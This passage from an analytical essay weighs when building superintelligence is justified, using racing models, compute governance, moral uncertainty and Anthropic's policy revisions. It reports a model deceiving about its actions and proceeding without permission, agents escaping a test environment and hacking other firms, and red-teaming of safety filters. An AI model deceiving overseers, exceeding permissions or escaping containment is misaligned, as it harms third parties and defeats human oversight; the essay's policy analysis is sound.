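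That argument assumes that they would receive the benefits. If only one person in ten gets the 1,400 years and the rest gain no extra years, the average remaining life after a successful launch is still 176 years, which gives a threshold of 77 percent. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no gain, and by the same reasoning they should accept no risk. Bostrom leaves open how the benefits would be shared between countries, or between the developers and everyone else.

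The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström says in *Full speed ahead!* that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that requiring a solid majority is reasonable. He expects most people to reject even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey as evidence. A consent rule would also affect some people without their consent, because those who would die during the delay never agreed to wait.

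Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and suggests that the wish of the old to protect their grandchildren roughly balances the wish of the young to save their grandparents, but this covers only people who are already alive.

Bostrom acknowledges these limits. He leaves future generations for later work and writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless advice by saying it was only the result of a calculation. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom offers his slogan about harbours only to readers who want a practical conclusion, but the slogan is still advice,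 and it is based on a calculation that leaves out most of what extinction would destroy.

### Humanity can recover from a delay

Jones points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each person faces the same risk of death either way, but the two are very different for humanity because the survivors of the second disaster could have children and rebuild.

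Losses from delay resemble the second disaster. They are permanent for the people who die waiting, but humanity survives and later generations can still have the cure. In the running example, building loses 20 and holding loses 32 when the loss from delay is 30. Suppose counting future people increases the loss from a catastrophe by a fraction F. Building then loses 20 × (1 + F) and holding loses 30 + 2 × (1 + F). Holding is better if all future generations together count for more than two thirds as much as the people alive today. This is a weaker assumption than the usual argument for delay makes. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* describes that argument as treating the losses of living people as negligible beside the loss of all future generations. Choosing when one moral view counts future people and another doesn't is a separate problem.

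Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can use Bostrom's reasoning but replace the death rate with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity during the wait. Suppose this chance is 0.1 percent, superintelligence would remove it, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 0.9 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years, compared with a best wait of eight months under Bostrom's figures for existing people. If the other dangers were ten times greater, at 1 percent a year, the best wait would fall to about eight years.

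## What if others build anyway?

People who call restraint infeasible seldom mean that it has no chance at all. Let q be the probability that everyone else holds off if this builder does. In the loss table, holding loses 5 if restraint succeeds and 25 if a rival builds, so its expected loss is

5q + 25 × (1 − q) = 25 − 20q

Building loses 20 in both cases, so holding is better if q is above 25 percent. A builder who thinks restraint will probably fail can still have good reason to hold.

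The threshold depends on how much would be lost if the rival built the system.

| Loss if the rival builds | Holding is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0% |
| 25 | 25% |
| 30 | 40% |
| 40 | 57% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than this builder, any chance that the rival will also hold off favours holding off, because nothing is lost if the rival builds anyway. A loss of 40 could mean that the rival is very careless, or that its victory would be a loss of 20 even if its system were safe.

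Reformulating loses 11 if restraint succeeds and 20 if it fails, for an average loss of 20 − 9q. It is better than building whenever q is above zero, but holding is better than reformulating when q is above 45 percent. This assumes that a builder who reformulates would notice in time that a rival had gone ahead.

An estimate of q has to be about what rivals would do if this builder stopped. Their racing while this builder races too is only weak evidence of that.

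### Does building first stop the rival?

The loss of 20 from building covers only this builder's own system. That is correct if building first prevents the rival from building or makes the rival's system harmless. Otherwise both systems pose a risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. The total risk is then 40 percent, compared with 25 percent from the rival alone.

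The total would be lower if both systems were likely to fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a training method that both builders use. But it couldn't be less than 25 percent, because adding a second dangerous system doesn't make the first one safer. Even if someone else will certainly build advanced AI, that alone is no reason to build it too. A second builder also has to explain how its own system would stop the rival system or make it safer.

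Let s be the probability that building first stops the rival. If an unstopped rival always builds, building has an expected loss of

20s + 40 × (1 − s) = 40 − 20s

If restraint has no chance of working, building is better only if the builder's chance of stopping the rival, s, is above 75 percent. If restraint has some chance of working, q, holding off is better when q is greater than s − 0.75. For a builder who is certain of stopping the rival, holding off is better only if q is above 25 percent. That threshold falls to 15 percent for a builder who is 90 percent confident, and to 5 percent for one who is 80 percent confident.

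This changes the earlier result for Plan A. Its proposers give it a 5 to 20 percent chance of success, which seemed too low for a company to hold off. But that result depended on the company being certain to stop its rivals by building first. If it is only 80 percent sure it would stop them, it should hold off at almost any chance of success in that range.

A commercial lead doesn't stop others from building, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all develop advanced models at the same time. Building first would stop them only if the system were powerful enough to block every other project and its owner were willing to use it that way. Such an owner would have enormous power over everyone else, which is itself dangerous.

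A more modest reason to build is that a leading company might influence others by spreading good safety methods or persuading governments to require them. In the example, building would do no worse than leaving the rival alone only if this influence cut the rival's risk from 25 percent to about 6 percent. A company that stops could still have some of that influence. Carlsmith points out that it could keep publishing safety research, with more of its resources free for the work, though it would fall behind the most advanced systems.

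### Tan's "suicide region"

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan models a race in which pre-emption is certain. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the player who deployed it wins a prize worth V. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The leader also pays a development cost of I. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

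Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both players, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and development costs 10. Leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects to gain overall only if it is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where both players race even though each expects to be worse off than if AGI had never existed. With a prize of 30, for example, the leader loses 6 on average and the follower loses 20.

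Doubling the size of the catastrophe to 200 raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower limit at 12.5. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players race even though racing is against their own interests. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so it has more reason to refrain when war would be more destructive.

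The incentive to race grows if each player believes that its own system would be safer. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D times the difference in the probability of safety. In the running example it is 100 × (0.80 − 0.75), or 5, which is the gap between building and holding when restraint fails. The premium rises with D, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe may feel the most pressure to build first.

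### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is a penalty for the leader if the system turns out to be unsafe. Because only the leader pays it, it doesn't cancel out. Both players suffer the catastrophe, so in the example deployment is in their joint interest only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. A penalty of 200, twice the loss from the catastrophe, raises the leader's own threshold to that level.

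Nobody could pay twice the damage of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect it. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This deposit can be smaller than the formula implies. The formula is for a penalty that the leader pays only when the system is unsafe, which in the example happens one time in five, whereas a developer who deploys without a certificate would lose the deposit every time. A deposit of 40 would therefore deter as much as a penalty of 200. Even smaller deposits would discourage some unsafe deployments.

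The other change is to share the prize. If the follower receives 40 percent of it, the threshold for racing also rises to 62.5, and if the players split it equally, neither has any reason to go first. A "windfall clause", a binding promise to share the profits from AGI, could do this. But the follower would have to trust the winner to keep the promise after gaining overwhelming power. The promise is hardest to believe in a winner-takes-all race, where sharing is most needed.

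Tan also predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only make people expect a larger D. But a disaster might make developers less confident that their systems are safe, which would affect the result. If the chance of safety fell from 80 to 40 percent, the prize would have to be worth 25 instead of 12.5 before anyone raced for it.

The model's main assumption is that someone always deploys. The game ends with the first deployment, so a player who waits always sees the rival go ahead. Suppose instead that the rival also waits with probability q, and that neither player gains or loses anything if nobody deploys. Leading is then better only if

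πV > I + q × (1 − π)D

If q is above zero, the size of the catastrophe is a deterrent again. When q is 50 percent, the threshold in the example doubles to 25. Tan's result is therefore a warning about races in which each side is certain that the other will continue, but it doesn't show that this certainty is justified.

### When each side would stop if the other did

Carlsmith argues that the incentives in the AI race may be less destructive than those of a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does and 10 percent if both go slowly. You have reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is going slowly,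 rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. The running example has the same structure if building first stops the rival. The table shows this builder's losses.

| | Rival would hold | Rival would build |
|---|---|---|
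| Holding | 5 | 25 |
| Building, if it stops the rival | 20 | 20 |
| Building, if the rival responds by building too | 40 | 40 |

With pre-emption, each side does best by matching its rival. If both think q is below 25 percent, both build, and each concludes that it was right about the other. If both think q is above 25 percent, both hold, and that conclusion is equally justified. Believing that restraint is infeasible can therefore make it infeasible. Without pre-emption, holding is better whatever the rival does.

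This reasoning works only if both sides take the danger seriously. As Carlsmith notes, a government that thinks the risk is imaginary may race regardless of what others do, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* compares these possibilities in a model of two states, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, both states pause without any agreement. If it would be much less bad, both race. In between, they may face a trust problem, where each would pause if the other did. The leading state may also pause while the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The states are most tempted to race when they are almost level.

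*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that companies that care only about profit may also hold back. In its model, two companies can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. Neither company wins the race outright, and each can respond when the other slows down.

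Let α be the rate at which a company's own development at full speed raises its profits, β the rate at which a rival's development lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the companies' behaviour changes at two levels of yearly risk:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

For example, suppose α is 10 percent a year, β is 5 percent and g is one half. If the risk of disaster is below 2.5 percent a year, the companies cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Between 2.5 and 5 percent, they may both race or both keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 5 percent, constant racing by both is not stable, because either would gain by slowing down for a while, even if the other never did.

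A greater risk therefore makes restraint easier in this model, because companies can avert the shared danger by slowing down. In Tan's model, a greater catastrophe makes no difference. But both risk levels rise with the profits from racing. If α and β were ten times higher, the levels would be 25 and 50 percent a year, so companies in a booming industry might keep racing at risks that would restrain companies in a mature one.

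Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Companies develop models internally before releasing them, and the longer the delay, the further ahead a company can get before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is between the two levels, the companies can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. Letting outsiders see what companies have built internally could therefore raise q without changing anyone's motives.

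### Chips are easier to control than algorithms

Those who want to stop building advanced AI need a way to check that others have stopped too. Carlsmith thinks computing power offers the best opportunity to do this. The most advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. AI developers run these chips in data centres that are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Governments could track the chips, inspect the data centres and limit the size of training runs.

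Algorithms are much harder to control, because researchers can improve them without conspicuous buildings or rare equipment. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months (plausibly 5 to 14 months). A secret project with a small share of the leader's computing power could therefore catch up during a pause. The table shows how long catching up would take if the project's algorithms kept improving at a steady rate.

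| Time for the required computing power to halve | With 10% of the leader's computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

Progress might slow during a pause, since researchers also need chips for experiments, or it might speed up as AI systems take over more of the research. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably prevent anyone from building world-ending systems for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades.

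A few years of restraint may make a large difference, depending on how much safety research reduces the risk in that time. Suppose restraint lasts two years before a rival builds, research halves the remaining risk each year, and the rival uses the results. The rival's risk falls from 25 percent to about 6, and delay adds a loss of about 1.5, so holding off loses about 8 instead of 25. If research removes only 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, holding off loses about 22, which is slightly worse than building at once.

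An agreement that also allows development to resume would need an international body to review safety cases. A national regulator can do this without passing a company's trade secrets to competitors, but an international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted with their most valuable algorithms. If those algorithms leaked, they would help the hidden projects that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Governments could ban further development and leave approval for later, but Carlsmith thinks countries are less likely to adopt a ban with no plan for ending it.

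### The dangers of enforcing restraint

The power needed to stop every project in the world could itself be dangerous. Carlsmith worries most about arrangements that merge AI development into a single project or let one country use military superiority to impose limits on the rest. Domestic regulation worries him less because the regulator doesn't need to own any powerful AI. Reliable control of algorithms might also require frightening levels of surveillance. But unrestrained development can concentrate power too, in a company or government that gets far ahead, so either approach could turn out to be more dangerous.

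Restraint could also help authoritarian states. Democracies might regulate themselves while others kept building, or an agreement might give their rivals time to catch up. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

In the running example, these dangers add to the losses but don't change q. If enforcement adds a loss of 5 when restraint succeeds, holding loses 10 in that case instead of 5, and the threshold for q rises from 25 to 33 percent. If enforcement adds 15 or more, holding is no better than building even when restraint is certain to succeed. Someone who fears a global authority this much can oppose restraint while accepting that it is feasible.

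Carlsmith supports serious efforts to restrain AI, including creating the means to stop, but he accepts that the available methods could do more harm than good even while a significant risk remained. That position is more defensible than rejecting restraint as impossible or assuming that any form of it would help.

### What have companies done so far?

In 2026, companies showed that they would sometimes accept short delays. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled after internal safety tests. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but more deceptive about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI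 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

This is good evidence that a company can give up a product that fails its own standard, even in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence that a company would hold off on building, because OpenAI had already built the model. Zeff reports that the company then worked on making its future models safer and expected them to be even more capable. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

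Companies have also paused or delayed training. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Delays of this length don't show what a company would do if holding back meant losing its place among the leaders.

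Employees doubt that their companies would accept that. Axios reports that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States government to support an international system for slowing AI development. They say that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

This situation fits a stag hunt at least as well as the prisoner's dilemma Axios calls it. In a prisoner's dilemma, companies would want to keep racing even after their rivals had stopped. The signatories say they would slow down if others did, and Altman has said OpenAI helped write the petition. Such statements are easy to make, and established companies might benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. Still, the statements are some evidence that the main obstacle is a lack of assurance that rivals would slow down too, rather than a wish to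 race.

### What could one country do?

The US government could provide that assurance among American companies by applying the same limit to all of them. Carlsmith considers this much more achievable than an international agreement, although he is still fairly pessimistic about it. The financial obstacles are large. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Altman of OpenAI said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, but his statement doesn't show what the government would agree to.

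If the United States held off alone, it could do so only for as long as it kept its lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at about a year, but planning around that figure is optimistic because Axios reports that freely downloadable Chinese models are narrowing the gap.

Even so, the leading country could use its lead to work on safety, then build before anyone overtook it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". If research halves the risk each year, waiting a year cuts it from 20 percent to 10, while the delay adds a loss of just under 1. The total is about 11, compared with 20 from building at once. If research removes only 10 percent of the risk each year, the total is about 19, barely an improvement. Both totals assume that the country still stops its rivals when it builds, and that it knows how far behind they are.

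This option requires no cooperation from China, so some restraint can be worthwhile even if q is zero. But a country that overestimated its lead would lose the chance to build first, and secret projects make that mistake more likely.

### Would China take part?

China's public response to the American proposals has been mixed. On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering", confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had also urged the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, and ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the ministry's criticism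 as a response to that demand.

Guo was more conciliatory on 15 September, when a journalist asked him about the calls for a slowdown and the risks of AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also said the Chinese authorities had just published a new version of their AI safety framework, and described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

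Neither statement accepts or rejects a slowdown. Guo's second reply suggests that the government takes loss of control seriously enough to discuss it in public, which a stag hunt requires. His support for the United Nations could mean a real interest in shared rules or a preference for slow negotiations while Chinese companies catch up.

Plan A's proposers gave their plan a 5 to 20 percent chance, which is a reasonable starting point for q if restraint has to be worldwide and last for many years. A pause of a year or two should be more likely, because it would require less trust and governments could enforce it mainly by controlling chips. The September exchange also suggests that q depends on what the United States offers. If the United States offered to slow its own companies while cutting off China's chips, China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage. China could reject that offer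 and still accept limits that applied equally to both countries.

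## When does doubt about the bar justify changing the standard?

In the running example, building is better than holding at any risk below 5 percent, or below 32 percent if the loss from delay is ten times as large. These figures are therefore the right bars, and each is the remaining risk of 2 percent plus the loss from delay.

The standard sets the bar at a 2 percent risk, which looks too strict even when little is lost by waiting. But a system with a 4 percent risk needs a shorter wait to get down to 2 percent than one that starts at 20 percent, so the loss from delaying it is less than 3, and the right bar for it is somewhere between 2 and 5 percent. A system with a 20 percent risk fails whether the bar is 2 or 5 percent.

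Scientists can try to forecast how long the wait would last and how much risk would remain afterward. But how much is lost by waiting also depends on ethical views, so even if two people agreed on every forecast, one could set the bar at 5 percent and the other at 32 percent. Doubt about the bar is therefore mostly doubt about values, which no test of an AI system can resolve.

Being good at building AI also doesn't give a company special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download, made a similar complaint in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) about the risk of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral has a commercial reason to say this, but that doesn't affect whether the point is right.

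### Acting on two bars at once

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend treating uncertainty about which moral view is right much like uncertainty about facts, at least where the views can be compared. The decision-maker scores each choice on each moral view, weights each score by their credence in that view, and adds up the results. In the example, this is the expected-loss calculation again, with moral views in place of possible facts.

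Someone who gives equal credence to the two estimates of the loss from delay gets a combined bar halfway between 5 and 32 percent, or 18.5 percent. A system with a 20 percent risk still narrowly fails. It passes only if the credence in the higher estimate is above 56 percent.

MacAskill and colleagues reject the simpler rule of acting on whichever view seems more likely, because it ignores how much is at stake on the other view. At 51 percent credence in the higher loss from delay, someone following that rule would build, even though holding off has the smaller expected loss (18.8, against 20 for building).

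If the bar is the only premise in doubt and the new standard halves the risk, changing the standard has an expected loss of 15.5 at equal credences, which is lower than for building or holding off. It does better than holding off once the credence in the higher loss from delay passes one third, and it never loses more than building. It can therefore take much less doubt about the bar to justify changing the standard than to justify building without meeting one.

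However, the new standard should require a risk well below 18.5 percent. At 18.5 percent, building at once is exactly as bad as waiting to meet the old standard, so a developer who spends time reducing the risk to that level gains nothing. If meeting the new standard causes a third of the usual harm from delay, it has to bring the risk below 13 percent to do better than holding off.

### When moral views share no scale

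Adding up losses requires a common unit, and rival moral views may not share one. One view might count years of life, while another holds that nobody may impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. It is hard to say how many years of life equal one violation of consent.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that some views can't be compared directly. They would rescale those that specify how much better one choice is than another, so that each has the same spread of scores across the available choices. Each view then has influence in proportion to its credence. For views that only rank the choices, they suggest a points system like those in some elections, where a choice earns points for every alternative it beats.

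Suppose the two losses from delay in the example belong to views of this kind. If both views get equal credence and the only options are building and holding, both methods rank the options equally. The earlier verdict against building depended on a gap of 15 on one view being larger than a gap of 12 on the other, and that comparison is no longer meaningful. If reformulating is also an option, both methods rank it first, holding second and building last, as expected loss does.

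But the points system can miss a bad compromise, because rankings don't reflect how little a weak standard reduces the risk. If the new standard cut the risk only to 18 percent, all three choices would get the same points, although reformulating would have the largest expected loss, at 23.5.

Views that do share a scale have the opposite problem, because the one with the highest stakes can settle everything. Take someone who is certain that delay loses 30 and would therefore set the bar at 32 percent. This person also has 10 percent credence in a view on which future generations together count 1,000 times as much as people alive today. The expected weight of a catastrophe is then

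0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,001 = 101

times what it was. The right bar falls to 2 + 30/101, or about 2.3 percent. Even at 1 percent credence in that view, the bar is only 4.7 percent.

This influence mostly lowers the bar. Several moral views treat extinction as far worse than a delay, but few treat a delay as much worse, because extinction permanently takes away everything that a delay postpones.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that uncertainty about facts creates the same difficulty, since a tiny chance of an enormous loss can also dominate an expected value. That is true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose a number. If each view had influence only in proportion to its credence, the view with 90 percent would prevail over the view with 10 percent, but this would ignore the high stakes that make the less likely view matter so much. There seems to be no neutral way to settle this, so anyone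 who sets a bar has to decide how far an improbable view with very high stakes should move it, and should state that decision openly.

### What a new standard could require

The most direct change is to raise the ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, say from 2 percent to 10. People can debate the number and see how much extra risk it allows. But someone still has to show that the risk is below the ceiling, which is difficult if tests can't distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

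A relative bar avoids that problem by comparing the builder with its rivals. It might allow a system that is no more dangerous than its rivals' systems, or one that adds little to the existing risk. In the example, a builder with a 20 percent risk passes because the rival's risk is 25 percent. If the rival has adopted the same rule, neither company has to improve. Small additions can also add up to a large risk. If five companies each add an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23 percent.

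Procedural duties don't set a level of risk. They might require a developer to publish its reasoning, invite outside reviewers or get its board's approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such a duty can produce. It argues that the expected harm from known misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and includes a review by Claude itself.

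Publishing these claims lets outsiders criticise them. But a developer can meet a duty to publish and still build, however high the risk. In the example, a purely procedural standard reduces the expected loss only if publication leads someone to make the system safer or stop it, which depends on regulators, customers or employees being willing to act on bad news.

### How Anthropic changed its policy

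Anthropic moved its Responsible Scaling Policy from fixed requirements towards relative and procedural ones in February 2026. In its post on version 3.0, Anthropic says it had originally defined the safeguards for the early levels in detail and left those for later levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood the dangers better.

Anthropic's old commitment to pause always allowed exceptions. GovAI points out that a footnote in the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover a competitor about to pass one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

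Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and this mostly didn't happen. Anthropic gives three reasons for rewriting the policy, which relate to different parts of the argument against building.

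| Anthropic's reason | What it puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which weakens the public case that the risk is high | The risk estimate, in both directions |
| The political climate is hostile to regulation | Restraint |
| A single company would find the higher requirements very hard to meet | No premise, since this is the fact that creates the dilemma |

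None of these reasons implies that people should accept a higher risk. Unclear test results are as consistent with underestimating the risk as with overestimating it, and Anthropic responded to them by adding safeguards as a precaution. The company complains that ambiguous evidence won't persuade anyone else to hold back, so this reason too is largely about restraint.

Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but it declined because this "would undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. Instead, it separated what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are still demanding. According to GovAI, they say that developers at certain levels of capability should give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely.

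The split therefore leaves Anthropic's view of acceptable risk roughly unchanged but changes what the company promises to do alone. GovAI describes the change as a reversal. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

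The same split appeared in November. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, who once dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from that impression, the exceptions in the small print are a weak defence. Mowshowitz expects the episode to make later agreements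 harder, between companies and with governments.

He also objects to the substance of the change. The old exception applied when a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic would add little to the danger. He reads the new policy as letting Anthropic cross first, even if the added risk is large. This objection is strongest when Anthropic is only slightly ahead, because its remaining commitments to delay apply when it has a clear lead.

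Yet Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic should have kept the promise for its own sake. He would rather the company admit openly that it won't keep the promise than break it quietly on the day of a release, and he says almost nobody wants a senseless pause just because an old document requires it. A company can be right to abandon a commitment and still deserve blame for making it carelessly.

GovAI defends the change by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which by its own account would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. Or it could have used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI considers an honest change better than either. Its first reaction was negative, though, and it still worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitments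 and not the new reports.

The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a better argument for reform than the difficulty of compliance, because a strict bar does not protect people if it makes the company that measures the risk reluctant to find any.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* made the harshest public criticism in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of "quietly weaken[ing] its safety pledges" and rejects its claim to be a safe AI company. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the campaign. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories.

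"Weakened" is a fair description of the February change, but "quietly" isn't, because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons. The signatories share a distrust of the company but don't agree on a better bar. They include Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop advanced AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known for urging faster progress.

The company's later behaviour is mixed evidence. Under version 3.1 of the policy, from April, Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and in November it used that freedom to delay training its next model. Nolan reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that it is moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve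 safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz. Investors seemed untroubled, since the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the news. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that test, though a much longer delay would.

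The non-binding goals have had some success as well. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method for getting past its own safety filters that was at least as effective as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished in October, almost three months early. This shows that a company can do useful work without being threatened. But Anthropic picks goals it thinks it can achieve, so meeting them doesn't establish that the remaining risk is acceptable.

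### Telling a correction from an excuse

A developer that can't meet its safety standard has a motive to conclude that the standard is too strict. That conclusion may be correct despite the motive. Two tests help distinguish a justified change from one that is merely convenient.

One test of a reason for changing the standard is whether it bears on how much risk is acceptable or only on what the standard costs the builder. The loss from delay in the loss table falls on everyone who has to wait for the benefits. Evidence that AI would cure more diseases than expected increases that loss, so it is a proper reason to raise the bar and accept more risk. A company's lost sales don't justify raising it, so if waiting would ruin the company but the public would lose only 3, the right bar is still 5 percent.

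Difficulty in meeting the standard can be an indirect reason to change it, because it may lengthen the wait. Under Bostrom's assumptions and at actual death rates, a delay cost of 3 corresponded to a wait of about four years, and a delay cost of 30 to more than twenty. A developer who learns that safety research will take twenty years instead of four therefore has a reason to reconsider a 5 percent bar. If the wait would never end, the alternative to building is never building, and Bostrom's threshold for that comparison was 97 percent. But being unable to meet the standard this year is little evidence of how long the wait would be, so a developer who relies on this argument should estimate the wait.

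The other test is whether the builder would have accepted the reason before finding out that it couldn't meet the standard. A company could have written in 2023 that it would loosen its standard if AI turned out to halve death rates, or if compliance would take more than twenty years. It is unlikely to have listed difficulty meeting the standard as a reason. Reasons recorded in advance are the easiest to trust because nobody knows yet whether they will support loosening the standard. The builder should also be willing to tighten the standard on the same grounds, for instance if the expected medical benefits shrink.

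The timing of Anthropic's reasons supports them fairly well. The company says it recognised from the start that it would probably be unable to meet some later requirements alone, and that it hoped governments would be coordinating by then. The failure of that hope is new information about restraint. However, the earlier policy already included a conditional exception for uncooperative rivals, and the company chose a broader exception after the requirements came to look unmeetable. The broader exception is harder to justify by what the company had accepted in advance.

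Judged by the test of acceptable risk, Anthropic's three reasons don't support a higher bar, and the company doesn't claim they do. They support the new policy only if Anthropic's rivals won't hold back and the world is safer with Anthropic in the race. Someone who thinks restraint has a fair chance, or that Anthropic's presence speeds up the race, has no reason to accept the change as a correction of the bar.

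### Systems outlast the standards that allowed them

A developer that lowers its bar can easily revise its policy to raise it again. Anthropic, for example, issued four updates to version 3 of its policy between April and July 2026. But raising the bar does nothing about systems the developer has already built. Thieves may have copied a model, customers may depend on it, or it may have helped to train its successors.

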